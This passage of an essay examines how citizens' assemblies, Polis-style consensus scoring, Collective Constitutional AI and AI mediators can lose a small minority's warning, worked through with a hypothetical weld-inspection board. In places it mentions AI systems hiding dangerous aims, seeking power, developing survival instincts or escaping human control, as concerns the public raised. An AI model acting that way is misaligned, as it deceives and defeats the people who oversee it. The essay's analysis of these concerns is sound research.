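Jürg Steiner and colleagues found that members of parliament gave better reasons on issues where opinion was less polarised, which seems to point the other way. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer reply that moderate disagreement is still disagreement, and that politicians have little reason to explain themselves to opponents who will not change their minds. If they are right, a warning does best in a group that is neither hostile nor unanimous.

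Many deliberative theorists would reply that they gave up on full consensus long ago. Jürgen Habermas accepts bargaining and compromise when people cannot agree. Simon Niemeyer and John Dryzek propose "meta-consensus", in which people agree on what is at issue but need not agree on the answer. Friberg-Fernros and Schaffer respond that most of these theorists still regard more agreement as better, so the problem returns to the extent that deliberation produces it. This response seems hasty when applied to meta-consensus. If all ten reviewers agree in writing that the strength of the weld is an open question, their agreement helps preserve the specialist's warning.

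Defenders of deliberation can also cite evidence from moderated groups. Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, James Fishkin and Kyu Hahn examined 21 deliberative polls, comparing small groups' attitudes before and after discussion across 2,601 group-issue pairs. They tested whether members became more alike, whether groups moved towards the nearer extreme, and whether groups moved towards the views of their socially advantaged members. None of these distortions was strong or routine. Opinions became slightly more alike, but on average groups moved slightly away from the extremes and from the views of their advantaged members.

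Fishkin invented the deliberative poll, so he had a stake in the result, but the sample is large. The results suggest that moderators, balanced briefings and private final answers can prevent much of the pressure that worries critics. But the participants never had to reach a consensus, so the results do not vindicate consensus-seeking. The measures also track a group's average and spread, which would barely change if one member in 15 gave up a well-founded fear.

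### Assemblies on artificial intelligence

Public bodies and campaigners have begun to hold assemblies on AI. Belgium brought together 60 residents in 2024, and Tech Policy Press' *Toward Representative AI Governance* lists later American efforts, including the Snohomish Civic Assembly on AI and the Utah Common Ground Panels. In September 2026 the campaign group Citizens' Track on AI was designing a toolkit for community assemblies. Companies and governments can ignore the advice of these assemblies, just as they can ignore the results of the online consultations that AI developers run.

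Some proposals would give randomly chosen citizens more power. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* outlines an American council of 100 people who would serve for two years and choose three constitutions, or sets of principles for AI systems. Members would select from drafts written by others, so they could not add a warning that every draft omitted. Experts from government and industry would also prepare their three months of training. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries with an open record of their hearings. If one jury in five took up a warning that the other four ignored, outsiders could check the record to find out why.

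The most ambitious proposal is in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay by Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. It calls for a citizens' assembly that reflects humanity's diversity and is independent of both companies and governments. The essay responds to the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, who both called for slower AI development in September 2026. It argues that the companies could not simply agree to slow down while the American and Chinese governments each feared giving the other an advantage. Landemore had already argued for citizen deliberation on AI in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023).

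The argument depends on the stag hunt game. Hunters catch a stag only if they all hold their positions, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. Everyone prefers the stag, so hunters leave only if they doubt the others. Suppose a share of the stag is worth four hares. With two hunters, holding position is the better choice if each thinks the other is more than 25% likely to do the same. With six, each of the other five must be more than 76% likely to hold. Landemore and Tang conclude that rival developers need assurance more than coercion. Independent evaluators could check whether a company is keeping to the agreed pace. But a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators hired by companies to apply the companies' own thresholds, so the assembly would act as a witness that all sides could believe.

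This works only if both governments prefer a shared slowdown to winning the race. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes President Donald Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, he would rather win the race than share a slowdown, and no witness will change that.

Worry about the pace of AI would be a majority view in such an assembly, at least among its American members. In five national polls that Hendrix compares, between 55% and 77% of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. A view held by 5% would have to be more specific. Some members might believe that even the slower pace carries a serious chance of catastrophe. Others might warn against a pause because they fear it would let a secret military programme take the lead.

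If 95% of members are content with a proposed pace and 5% think it could end in disaster, the outcome depends on the threshold and the default.

| Support needed to change the default | Default: development continues | Default: development stays paused |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | It continues | It resumes |
| 80% | It continues | It resumes |
| Unanimity | It continues | It stays paused |

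The 5% can prevent development only if the default is a pause and ending it requires unanimity. That rule would be unworkable in a large assembly because, even if each member rarely objected by mistake, someone would block most safe proposals. With a paused default and an 80% threshold, the worried share would have to grow from 5% to just over 20% to keep the pause in place, so those members would need time to speak and supporting witnesses.

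In an essay the month before, *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore suggested starting with an online consultation run through AI models, followed by live online deliberation and finally national assemblies leading to a global one. She wants the consultation to report differences between regions rather than "papering over real disagreement". This would make a warning more visible if it is common in one region, but a view held by 5% of people everywhere would remain at 5% in every regional report. The consultation's main product would also be a "minimal, broadly endorsed statement", which by definition leaves out views that few people endorse.

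The assembly's role as a witness could make this worse, because any government that wanted to leave the agreement could quote a divided verdict. The organisers would therefore have a reason to make the assembly look united. A permanent body might also suffer from the consensus paradox, with members defending last year's pace after forgetting the arguments against it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on lotteries and deliberation more generally, and favours studying the enduring groups through which citizens act together. Such groups can keep pressing a warning after an assembly has voted it down.

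A different division of labour might protect a small minority better. In *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should accept, and that they should set limits before an emergency instead of diagnosing technical incidents during one. An assembly could decide, for instance, that developers must stop if the chance of a catastrophe exceeds one in a thousand. Evaluators, rather than assembly members, would judge whether a frightened engineer was right about a particular system. If the evaluators disagreed as widely as the tank board, someone would still have to decide how to combine their estimates.

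## Alignment assemblies and AI mediators

In an alignment assembly, participants usually read short statements on a screen, vote on them alone and add their own, without holding a meeting. A formula is then used to identify what they agree on. Nobody has to interrupt a chair or contradict a colleague, so most of the pressures that silenced engineers before the Challenger launch are absent. A warning can still be lost when the organisers decide which statements to admit, merge or pass on to the developer.

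The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies*, an overview of the consultations the organisation began running in 2023, lists five with different partners. The assembly with OpenAI asked which risks of language models the American public most wanted to measure and reduce, and the one with Anthropic asked how AI systems should behave. The one with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked how government policy should respond to generative AI, covering copyright, compensation, discrimination, public services and wider social effects. The other two dealt with AI's effect on democracy and with the use of openly licensed work in AI training. The choice of question already limits what people can warn about. For example, a Taiwanese participant who feared a catastrophe would have had to raise it as a wider social effect.

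### One statement's route into a chatbot's training

In the Anthropic project, about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution, which is a list of principles for training a chatbot. During training, a grader model picks which of two responses to a prompt better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from these choices. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps in enough detail to follow one statement through all of them: "The AI shouldn't act in a way that might threaten humanity."

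The organisers recruited 1,002 adults who matched the US population in age, gender, income and region, but admitted only people who said they had discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and had read news about it in the past four months. They added this filter because pilots without it had attracted too many useless submissions. Huang and colleagues thought it would not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of a product requires much less interest than recently talking and reading about the technology, so the participants probably followed AI more closely than most Americans. It is unclear whether that made them more or less worried.

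The statement was one of 21 examples the organisers supplied to show participants what a suitable statement looked like. They adapted it from the constitution Anthropic was already using and labelled it as relevant to existential risk. Participants had to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on at least 30 statements before they could write their own.

According to Anthropic's own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project removed participants' statements that were hateful, meaningless, repetitive, irrelevant or technically infeasible, as well as those about what the product could do rather than about values. For example, the project removed a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records and to limit its use for crime. It would probably also have removed a warning that Anthropic's next model had a one-in-ten chance of escaping human control, because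 that is not a rule a chatbot can follow.

The organisers ranked the remaining statements by group-informed consensus, a score between 0 and 1 that Huang and colleagues call group-aware consensus. They had counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, so they took the highest-scoring public statements until those also contained 95 ideas, which put the cut-off at 0.723. They matched the number of ideas because training was more likely to work if the new constitution resembled the old one. They did not choose 0.723 as an important level of agreement.

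The statement about threatening humanity passed. The researchers then merged it with a participant's statement, "The AI should not wish to eradicate humans". The result became Principle 24 of the finished constitution, an instruction to identify the response "less likely to threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity".

The participant had written about what an AI might wish, but the principle concerns what it might do. The researchers made the same change to a statement that AI should not have "the ambition to rule or lead humans", turning it into a preference for the response least likely to control, rule or lead people. Neither principle expresses the fear that an AI system could behave well while hiding dangerous aims.

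### What the process dropped

| Stage | What remained |
|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements |
| Moderation | 275 statements |
| Cut-off | 95 ideas, from fewer than half of the 275 statements |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles |

Moderators removed about three-quarters of the submissions, far more than the vote did. Huang and colleagues do not say how many of these were duplicates or nonsense and how many the moderators judged irrelevant. The voting cut-off then excluded more than half of the rest, since the median score was 0.70.

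Many statements near the cut-off could have passed or failed by chance. The 275 statements averaged at most about 140 votes each. With two opinion groups of equal size, the standard error for a statement near the cut-off would be about 0.05, which is more than the gap between the cut-off and the median. But sampling error would not have lifted a warning over the cut-off if only 8% of people accepted it.

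Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) prints the public's 75 principles beside the company's 58. Only principle 24 on the public's list mentions a threat to humanity as a whole. Anthropic's list has three such principles, covering overall threats to humanity, existential risk and long-run risk. If training used every principle equally often, threats to humanity would come up in 1.3% of comparisons under the public's constitution and 5.2% under Anthropic's. Anthropic's list also has more on power-seeking, self-preservation and keeping humans in control.

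This difference may be weak evidence of what the public wanted. The researchers merged repeated ideas on the public's list but left the repetition in Anthropic's, where "harmless" appears six times. They published six of the rejected statements, including proposals that AI should be an ordained minister and that it should not give advice. None of the six concerns a catastrophe, but they are a small sample of well over a hundred rejections. The organisers' own suggestion that AI should be obedient to the user, which they had also labelled as relevant to existential risk, has no counterpart among the 75 principles. Because the organisers published the votes, other researchers can rescore every statement under a different rule.

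The researchers tested the finished model's knowledge, mathematics, social bias, and political opinions, and how helpful and harmless people found it. They did not test whether it would try to gain power or avoid human control, so the results cannot show whether the thinner coverage mattered. Another of the public's principles, to prefer the "least scary" response, could make a model play down real dangers. The researchers did not test for this, but when they asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public's constitution declined, while the one trained on Anthropic's wrote it.

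### How Polis scores a statement

The project ran on the consultation platform Polis, which uses people's votes to sort them into opinion groups. The software finds the two dimensions that best capture how participants differ, places everyone on the resulting map and groups those who are close together. It then estimates, for each group, the probability that a member agrees with a statement, and multiplies the estimates:

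score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B) × …

To avoid extreme estimates from a handful of votes, Polis adds one agreeing vote and one non-agreeing vote to each group's count. If 55 of 100 members agree, the estimate is 56/102. The scores for two groups of 100 would be as follows:

| Agree in group A | Agree in group B | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 55 | 56/102 × 56/102 | 0.30 |
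| 90 | 10 | 91/102 × 11/102 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 8 | 9/102 × 9/102 | 0.008 |

The first statement has 110 supporters and the second has 100, but the first scores three times as high because its support comes from both groups. This scoring is meant to stop a large group from outvoting a small one. To reach the cut-off in the Anthropic project, a statement needed about 85% agreement in both groups. A "pass" lowers the score as much as a "disagree" does, so people who pass because they don't know whether a danger is real help keep statements about it off the list.

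The score measures how many people accept a statement, not how good the evidence for it is. If the welding specialist submitted "The seam on the new tank is defective", voters would see only that sentence, so it would get the same score whether she had clear photographs or just a hunch.

A minority must also form its own opinion group before the formula protects it. Suppose 80 of 1,000 participants object to a statement that everyone else accepts. If they are spread evenly across two groups, agreement in each is 92% and the statement scores about 0.84, well above the cut-off. If the 80 form a third group, the score falls to about 0.01. People who share one unusual fear but otherwise vote like everybody else will not form a group, because their votes on one statement barely affect the map. Even a minority with its own group could only keep other people's statements from ranking highly. A warning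 that all 80 supported and everyone else rejected would score below 0.01 whether or not the 80 formed a group.

Huang and colleagues measured polarisation as one minus the gap between the share of participants who agree with a statement and the share who disagree. The median was 0.25, and they took the low figures as a sign that participants broadly agreed. A warning that 8% accept and 92% reject would score 0.16, below the median, so it would not look controversial.

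### Bridging between groups

Group-informed consensus is a form of bridging-based ranking, which favours statements supported across groups that tend to disagree, rather than those with the most total support. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023), in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, used another form, which scored each statement by its level of agreement in the least supportive group. By this measure, the three statements in the table would score 0.55, 0.10 and 0.08. The researchers defined groups by characteristics such as age, religion and political party. People who fear a rare disaster are unlikely to coincide with any of these groups. If 8% of people in every group objected to a policy, it would still score 0.92.

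Konya and colleagues ran their process three times with Americans to write guidelines on how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccine information and wars. Between 75% and 81% of participants supported the final versions. The language model GPT-4 turned points of agreement into draft clauses, and experts then pointed out gaps and unusual cases. The experts could raise a technical warning that few members of the public would think of, although the organisers found these experts through their own contacts. Participants in the final vote also read reasons for and against the policy, but the organisers selected the reasons that most people agreed with, so a reason held by only one person would probably not have appeared.

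Ranking by consensus can also hold back a majority's warning. In *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI*, Kroner Dale, Narayanan and Megill describe a consultation of more than 1,000 people on Polis 2.0, a newer version of the platform. The consultation produced two groups. One, with 773 people, was very interested in regulating AI, and the other, with 273, was more optimistic about AI and somewhat more worried about government overreach. If 90% of the larger group and 10% of the smaller one accepted a warning, 69% of participants would support it, but its score would be about 0.09. A statement that 40% of each group accepted would rank higher, with a score of 0.16.

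A warning with 8% support would lose an ordinary majority vote too, so the consensus score does not cause its defeat. The score matters most for warnings that most people accept but one opinion group rejects. Moderation may matter less on the newer platform, where moderators removed about 300 of 1,300 comments. Existential risk has its own heading in the Polis 2.0 slides, but the five topics participants considered most important were privacy, regulation, deepfakes, jobs and education.

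### OpenAI's assembly on risks

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports the results of the assembly with OpenAI, which asked 1,000 Americans what would make AI safe for the public. Over two weeks in June 2023, participants saw pairs of statements and chose the one they preferred. Each statement received a score out of 100 based on its wins and losses. The organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements and participants wrote the other 44, including the five highest-scoring.

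The organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories. The advanced AI category contained ten statements on dangers such as AI agents taking over or developing survival instincts. It had the sixth-highest average score, ahead of discrimination, jobs and privacy, and the only specific types of risk ranked above it were misuse and unreliable performance. Yet none of the assembly's four main findings and six recommendations is about advanced AI. Overreliance on AI has both a finding and a recommendation, although the category on AI's effects on human thinking ranked only twelfth. The organisers had a reason to highlight overreliance, since the most popular single statement mentioned it. In an appendix they also suggest testing AI systems for power-seeking and existentially risky behaviour, but a manager who read only the summary would miss this concern.

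Moderators removed a statement that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL", on the grounds that nobody could act on it. OpenAI could have stopped developing AI, so the moderators presumably meant that the company would not consider it. They kept a statement that AI models are dangerous and need regulating like nuclear weapons, which finished third from bottom with a score of 35. That score does not show how many people felt strongly. The statement would win about 36% of its contests if 8% of participants always chose it and the others chose it 30% of the time, but also if everyone were mildly unenthusiastic about it.

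Six participants later joined a discussion with OpenAI. One worried that governments and other people would come to rely on AI models that made better decisions than humans, and that this "will make us lose control over our life". The organisers classed this as overreliance and recommended testing for it, for example by measuring how often users accept false information. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but did not mention loss of control.

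The classification is defensible, because the participant was talking about relying on AI. But the recommended tests mostly concern people who trust AI when it is wrong, whereas this participant feared what would happen when it was usually right. King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong call this kind of mistake misidentified dissent. OpenAI answered a concern close to the participant's, and a reader of the exchange could easily think it had answered the participant's as well.

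### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind went further in 2024 with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that writes new statements for a group instead of ranking the ones its members have written. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes a paragraph on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
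2. A language model drafts a number of statements, for example 32, that the whole group might accept.
3. A second model uses each member's paragraph to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The system combines these predictions as if it were counting votes in a ranked-choice election.
4. The members rank the leading drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
5. The system uses the critiques to draft and rank revised statements. The members rank these too, then choose between the original winner and the best revision.

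The procedure took about 15 minutes per question. Participants endorsed the machine's statements more than those of human mediators, preferred statements revised after critiques, and ended up less divided than at the start. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but the revised ones tended to give the minority more than its proportional weight.

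This result counts against the idea that seeking agreement buries minority views, because the machine is designed to find a statement that everyone can endorse. A likely explanation is that people who already like a draft have little to add, while a dissenter has a specific complaint that the next draft can accommodate. On the tank board, even a proportional share would give the specialist one sentence in a ten-sentence recommendation. That would be enough to alert a plant manager if the sentence mentioned the photographs and her estimate of one in ten, but not if it said only that the board took the quality of welds seriously.

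The experiments do not show how an AI mediator's statement would treat one person's warning. In a dispute about the voting age, the minority is the smaller side of a familiar argument, whereas a warning may come from one person who knows something nobody else does. A statement can reflect a minority's opinions fairly and still omit the detail a warning depends on. The fall in division is also ambiguous, because a group becomes less divided if the majority takes a warning seriously or if the person who raised it gives up.

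The rule for combining preferences could help or hurt a lone member. Suppose nine reviewers would rate a draft approving the tank 7 out of 7, and the specialist would rate it 1. A draft asking for a scan first would get 5 from each of the nine and 7 from her. The approval wins by 6.4 to 5.2 if the rule averages the ratings, but the scan wins by 5 to 1 if the rule compares only each draft's lowest rating. An earlier version of the machine was tested with both kinds of rule. The 2024 version combined rankings instead, so that nobody could gain influence by exaggerating, and under that rule the nine would outvote the specialist. Tessler and colleagues note that designers could change the rule to amplify minority voices, but as with the arithmetic mean, this would also give more power to a member whose fear was groundless.

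In their 2026 assessment, Tessler and colleagues argue that platforms such as Polis may miss the reasoning behind people's votes, and that AI mediators could bring that reasoning into much larger discussions. They also warn that language models are opaque and unpredictable, which could make people doubt that a statement fairly reflects what they wrote. They propose building explicit fairness rules into the system and using tools that examine a model's internal workings to check that it follows them.

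### Who should write the conclusion

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) want AI to play a smaller part. In *Position*, they argue that it should help people reflect, summarise and group their contributions, and keep discussions civil, but should not reach conclusions for them. They point out that minority views are often under-represented in the text that language models learn from and in the summaries they write. They still cite the Habermas Machine as an example of how AI can identify areas of agreement. On the tank board, a system that followed their advice might show that nine members agreed and one did not, and leave the specialist's words unchanged.

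A warning can be lost even when people choose the wording. In the Anthropic project, people did the merging by hand, and they changed wording about what an AI might wish into wording about what it might do. An AI mediator at least lets dissenters read the draft and object before it becomes final, which the participants in that project could not do.

Developers have kept consulting the public since those early projects. OpenAI chose ten teams, including Konya's, from nearly 1,000 applicants to design democratic ways of setting rules for AI, and created a Collective Alignment team. According to Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, the company has since surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and found broad agreement with it. Such a survey can show that people accept what a company has written, but it is a weak way to learn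 about dangers the company has left out.

Some newer systems do not need people to be present. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform on which an AI agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and then takes part in discussions on the user's behalf. The agents write candidate statements and rank one another's, and the platform publishes a single winning statement. By May 2026 it had hosted 140 discussions.

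Agents working from memory gave opinions that were more alike (average similarity 0.745, where 1 means identical) than those of users whom they had interviewed about the topic (0.649), although the second figure rests on only 33 opinions. In one discussion, 36 of the 54 opinions from agents began with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not produce more distinctive opinions. Low and colleagues suspect that the models' default views were replacing the information the agents had about the people they represented. Such defaults would leave out an unusual fear. If the welding specialist had last spoken to her agent before she saw the photographs, it would also have no reason to object to the tank.

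Some of the platform's features could help her. An agent can add a statement if it judges that an important position is missing, and a new statement starts in the middle of everyone's ranking instead of at the bottom. Users can correct what their agents have written at any time, and a weekly e-mail highlights the contribution most likely to misrepresent them. The platform then recalculates the result, so a late warning can still change it.

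### Shared values and disputed probabilities

Nearly everyone can agree that an AI system should not threaten humanity, including people who think the danger is imaginary. Participants' support for that statement in the Anthropic project therefore does not show how likely they thought such a threat was. In most disputes over rare catastrophes, both sides want to avoid the disaster but disagree about its probability, so a tool for finding shared values may identify consensus without addressing their disagreement.

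Voting on the probability itself does not solve the problem. Suppose 80 of 1,000 participants put the chance of some catastrophe at 10% and the other 920 put it at 0.01%. On Polis, a statement that the chance is above 0.5% would have 8% support and a score below 0.01. The average of their estimates is about 0.8%, which would justify any precaution worth taking at 0.5%. As on the tank board, the vote and the average give opposite answers, and neither method involves checking the evidence behind the estimates.

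These tools are better suited to conditional questions, such as whether developers should pause if evaluators find a risk above the kind of limit that Xiyue wants citizens' assemblies to set. Worried people might agree because they expect the evaluators to find a risk that high, while sceptics might agree because they don't expect it. The agreement could break down once the evaluators reported, but by then the sceptics would have committed to a threshold.

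An AI mediator could also draft the kind of meta-consensus that Niemeyer and Dryzek propose, by describing the disagreement in terms that both sides accept. For the tank board, it might write that nine members relied on the manufacturer's file, that one saw photographs of the seam, and that nobody else has examined it. All ten could endorse this statement, because it is accurate and requires nobody to concede. They might still prefer a smoother text that hides this difference. Researchers could test this by giving one member of each group an alarming fact and counting how often the final statement included it.

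## Trials of techniques for drawing out dissent

Researchers have tested several older techniques for drawing out dissent, sometimes with hidden-profile tasks. The trials measured how comfortable members felt, how much information they shared or how good their decisions were. These outcomes often diverged, so a technique can make the tank board's meeting feel more thorough without improving the tank's safety.

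### Devil's advocates

A devil's advocate argues against the group's preferred option because someone has assigned that role. Authentic dissent comes from a person who believes it.

Early research favoured devil's advocates. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk's 1990 review found that people who heard one made better judgements than people who did not. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite this review and Katzenstein's 1996 review as evidence that artificial dissent improves group decisions. The main alternative is dialectical inquiry, in which a group debates two conflicting proposals. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared the two methods in 25 groups working on a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate based their plans on better assumptions but took longer to plan.

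Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) point out in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making* that in the typical study of this kind, every member received the same information. The benefit may therefore have come from individuals thinking harder about facts they already had. Thinking harder would not be enough for the tank board, where nine reviewers have never seen the photographs of the seam.

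In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) tested groups whose members held different clues to a murder mystery. Some groups had a devil's advocate, whom the researchers told to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage others to think differently (Roberto, 2012, *Devil's Advocates*). These groups made better decisions than those without an advocate, but they also had more personal friction, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The improvement was small and came from a subset of only 25 groups.

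The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found that an assigned dissenter can strengthen the majority's view. Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018) describes the experiment. Each participant discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case and learned that two others shared her preference for a low award. In some versions, the remaining group member argued for a high award, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Nemeth scripted the same arguments for both. Participants then listed their thoughts about the case, and those who had faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further support for their original position instead of exploring other possibilities.

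In a 2001 follow-up, Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions people came up with. An authentic dissenter improved both more than any of three devil's advocates did. One advocate's real opinion was unknown, one openly disagreed with the assigned position and one openly agreed with it. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending. That explains only part of the result, because the advocate who agreed with the assigned position was not pretending and still did worse than an authentic dissenter.

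People also have good reason to give less weight to an objection that someone was assigned to make. Suppose a reviewer would object to 80% of defective tanks and 5% of sound ones. Her objection multiplies the odds of a defect by 16. A devil's advocate objects to every tank, so his objection is not itself evidence of a defect, and only the content of his argument should count.

Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey compared real and assigned dissent in 2002, with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Some groups agreed at the start and others were split, and some of each kind used a devil's advocate. The researchers looked at whether groups sought information that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

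These results are easier to reconcile if an advocate mainly helps people voice doubts they already have. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schultz-Hardt and Frey (2008) had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives to study escalation of commitment, the tendency to keep investing in a losing option. Escalation fell in groups that both disagreed at the start and used a devil's advocate. The murder mystery may have suited the technique for a similar reason, since a question about one suspect could prompt another player to mention a clue.

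On the tank board, an advocate who asked whether anyone had looked at the seam would give the welding specialist an easy chance to speak up. The same question would get no answer if nobody on the board had seen the photographs. The chair should not make the specialist the advocate, because her colleagues might then assume that she was arguing against the tank only because it was her job.

### Making a group go through every option

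Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues tested a more elaborate procedure on 84 students in 28 groups. Each group made four decisions, such as which apartment to rent or which manager to hire, with three options each time. In half the groups, members took turns arguing for each option, whatever their own preference, before a final free discussion. These groups mentioned 44% of the facts that only one member knew, compared with 38% in groups that simply talked.

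This did not lead to reliably better decisions. In the first three choices, which were hidden profiles, groups found the best option only 7% of the time. When most or all members favoured the same option beforehand, the group chose it in 74 of 81 cases. No group found a best option that nobody had favoured at the start. Sharing private facts usually goes with better decisions, and Nicholson et al. cite a review that found a correlation of 0.56. An extra six percentage points may have been too little to matter, or members may have stopped listening once they had a favourite.

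The fourth choice tested whether the procedure could do harm. Each member's own facts already pointed to the best option, so encouraging objections might have led the group to reject it. Groups chose correctly 89% of the time, and the procedure made no reliable difference. This is one of the few tests of whether encouraging dissent spoils good decisions, although with 14 groups of each kind, it could have missed a moderate effect.

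Experienced decision-makers did no better than students. In *Quality of group decisions by board members* (Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues, 2021), 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations worked in groups of three on a hidden-profile task about hiring a manager. Of the 42 groups that reached a unanimous decision, only eight chose the best of the three candidates, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

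| Members who favoured the best candidate beforehand | Groups that chose that candidate |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 18 |
| One | 2 of 16 |
| Two | 5 of 7 |
| Three | 1 of 1 |

A lone supporter of the best candidate therefore rarely persuaded the group. Groups with a lone supporter of the best option usually succeeded in the airline experiment, which had a very similar design, but those students had no time limit and knew that their facts differed, while the board members had 15 minutes and nobody told them that their information differed.

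About half of the Dutch groups used a discussion procedure. Some drew cards to decide who would speak for each candidate, and others filled in a table of strengths and weaknesses. Of the groups that reached a decision, three of 21 with a procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of 21 without one. With so few groups, the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 33 percentage points to a gain of about 14, so the trial neither supports the procedures nor proves them useless.

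The board members did think the procedures had helped. On a scale from 1 to 7, groups that used one rated their own weighing of pros and cons at 5.99, compared with 5.44 for the others. They also talked for about two and a half minutes longer. Neither confidence nor satisfaction was related to choosing the best candidate. So if the tank board's members feel they have been thorough, that isn't evidence that they have used the specialist's photographs.

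Greitemeyer and colleagues list other remedies that failed to reduce groups' preference for facts everyone knows. These include asking members to collect all the information before stating preferences, holding them accountable for the decision, and warning them that they hold different information. Telling members where to look for private facts helped. A chair often doesn't know who holds what, but on a board of specialists the chair can guess and say, "Only one of us has examined the welds, so let's hear from her." This is more specific than asking whether anyone has concerns.

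### Writing first and imagining failure

One technique is to have members write down their judgements before anyone speaks. Everyone did this in both the Dutch trial and the student trial, and most groups still followed the initial majority, so the technique is not enough to make a group use what a minority knows. The trials can't show whether it helped, because no group skipped it.

Written dissent is probably more useful when it includes evidence the other members can examine, since a preference alone records only that someone disagreed. In the experiments on forgetting, groups did far better when members kept their notes. The specialist would therefore help the group more by writing "10%, because of the mark in these photographs" than by writing only "hold". A coordinator could then circulate that reason anonymously, as in the Delphi method.

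In a premortem, a technique devised by the psychologist Gary Klein, members imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. This makes criticism part of the task, so the specialist would not seem disloyal if she wrote "the seam split". Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the technique in 2010 on a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic. People who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than people who criticised it in the usual way or listed its pros and cons.

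Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident. A premortem might lower confidence in a sound plan just as much, and the flu study did not test whether people made better decisions afterward. Participants also list causes of failure without estimating their probabilities. If ten reviewers each wrote down three, the board would have up to 30 possible disasters, and the seam might be listed between an earthquake and a lorry crash. The members would still need to estimate how likely each one was and decide which to investigate. Otherwise a serious warning could get lost in the list, as in NASA's files on critical shuttle parts.

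### AI that objects or passes on objections

An AI system has no promotion at stake when it argues against the majority. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 South Koreans in 24 online groups. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", who believed that the seniors' evaluation would affect her pay. Each group chose a team leader to promote and a contractor to hire, making one decision with AI and the other without it.

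In half the groups, the AI system posted its own counterarguments every eight messages. In the other half, the junior could also send private messages to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell whether an objection came from the junior or the AI.

| Juniors' average results | No AI | AI counterarguments | AI counterarguments and relayed messages |
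|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling marginalised (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Feeling safe to disagree (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The counterarguments made juniors feel less isolated but no safer. When the AI relayed their messages, juniors felt worse on every measure of comfort, even though they seemed to write more. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors watched colleagues dismiss their ideas and couldn't defend them as their own. Hiding the author protected the junior from blame, but it also hid that a colleague sincerely held the view. In Nemeth's experiments, that sincerity was part of what made dissent effective.

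Neither system gave the juniors much influence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, report that decisions matched the seniors' preferences about 80% of the time across all conditions. The tasks had no correct answer, so nobody can say whether the decisions got better or worse. The juniors were also told to favour bold options and the seniors to be cautious, so a junior who warned of a danger might have found the seniors easier to persuade. With only 12 juniors using each system, the averages could have been rather different in another sample.

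Xia, Wang and colleagues, in *Consensus or Diversity?*, compared an AI system that looked for common ground with one that introduced missing points of view. At Delft University of Technology in 2026, 16 students in four groups discussed two Dutch climate policies, using a different system for each policy. The diversity system drew on a survey of more than 12,000 people. After each round, it described a type of person whose view was absent and presented evidence for that view.

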